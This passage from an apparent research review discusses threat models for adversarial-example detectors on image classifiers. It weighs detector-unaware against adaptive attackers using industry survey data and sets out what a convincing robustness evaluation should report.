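Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

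### Is the unaware attacker more realistic?

Collaert and colleagues question whether white-box attacks should be the main benchmark. They argue that an attacker unaware of the detector is the realistic case, since real attackers often have little contact with the system beyond some probing.

There is evidence that the attackers assumed in academic research have unusual access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack in only 4.1% of cases, and for attacks that don't require access to the model in 34.6%. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues likewise report abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics.

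This evidence also suggests that the detector-blind tests may be unrealistic. Collaert and colleagues' unaware attacker still has the classifier's weights, which the survey suggests is rare, and both PGD and CW need gradients. The weights may be easier to get than the 4.1% suggests, since 48.1% of respondents fine-tune models from third parties, and an attacker might obtain the original model. If real attackers don't compute gradients, a gradient-free attack such as Square would be a more realistic test. On CIFAR-10, purification against the L-infinity version of Square gives 64.96% accuracy with the PGD-trained flow and 67.74% with the CW-trained flow, compared with 88.48% with the Gaussian variant. Nobody has reported how well the velocity score detects this attack.

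An attacker who uses simple tactics may still know about the detector. For example, a spammer who keeps altering a picture until it gets through is adapting to the detector without using any mathematics.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues reject threat models in which the attacker does not know about the defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except a small secret, such as a key. They allow a defence to have secrets if the defender can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the system.

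The existence of a detector is a poor secret by this standard. If a detector refuses to label the inputs it flags, each refusal reveals that it exists, even when the alarm is false. At a 1% FPR, an ordinary user who submits 100 clean images has a 63% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Once the secret is out, the operator can't easily replace it. DAAIN's sampling positions are a better secret, but changing them means training a new flow on the new activations.

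Secrecy is more plausible when the detector silently passes flagged inputs to a human reviewer, or when the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but gave them no access to the outputs. Secrecy may also be more plausible for network intrusion detection systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that these systems aren't built for outsiders to query, and that their features are strongly constrained, which makes gradient attacks harder. Secrecy is least plausible for a public service with unlimited queries, which 15.5% of the survey's respondents offered, or for a product that attackers can buy and study.

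A result against attackers who don't know about the detector can be worth having, but only for a system whose operator can explain why attackers won't find out about the detector. Such a test is also a useful first check, because a detector that misses these attackers will also miss those who know about it.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist for testing defences. For a flow-based detector, four requirements matter most:

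- The attack has to pursue a joint objective, a wrong label and a score below the threshold, with access to the complete system. An attack succeeds only if it achieves both on the same image.
- If the detector uses randomness, the test should include repeated queries. A detector that catches an attacked image 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, lets it through at least once in ten attempts with a probability of 65%. This applies to the path residual and to likelihoods with a random divergence estimate, but not to FlowPure's velocity score.
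- The paper should give the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that the detector accepts, both clean and attacked. An accepted image with the right label does no harm, while a detector that rejects everything catches every attack and is useless.
- The TPR should come with a low, fixed FPR and enough clean images to measure it. With 512 images, the number in FlowPure's white-box tests, a 1% FPR corresponds to about five false alarms.

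Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and for which no change within the attack budget makes the system accept the image with a wrong label. It is directly comparable to the robust accuracy of classifiers at half that budget.

Testing a detector against attackers who know about it isn't enough if their attacks are too weak. Tramèr describes a detector for handwritten digits that apparently missed at most 5% of such attacks, at a false positive rate of up to 20%, when the attacker could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 8.9. That limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should flag, so the reported attack can't have been close to the strongest one.

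A plot of attack success against budget would expose this kind of problem. Success should never fall as the budget grows, and it should approach 100% when the budget is large enough to replace the image. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of whether the attack is strong enough, with a version for detectors. The test could have revealed weak evaluations of 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later broke. A pass doesn't prove that a defence is robust, but an attack that fails the test probably makes the defence look better than it is.

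A first test of this kind on the velocity score should take fairly little work and compute. Collaert and colleagues have published their code, and computing the score's gradient takes only one backward pass through the flow, whereas their white-box tests of the purifier involved several steps.
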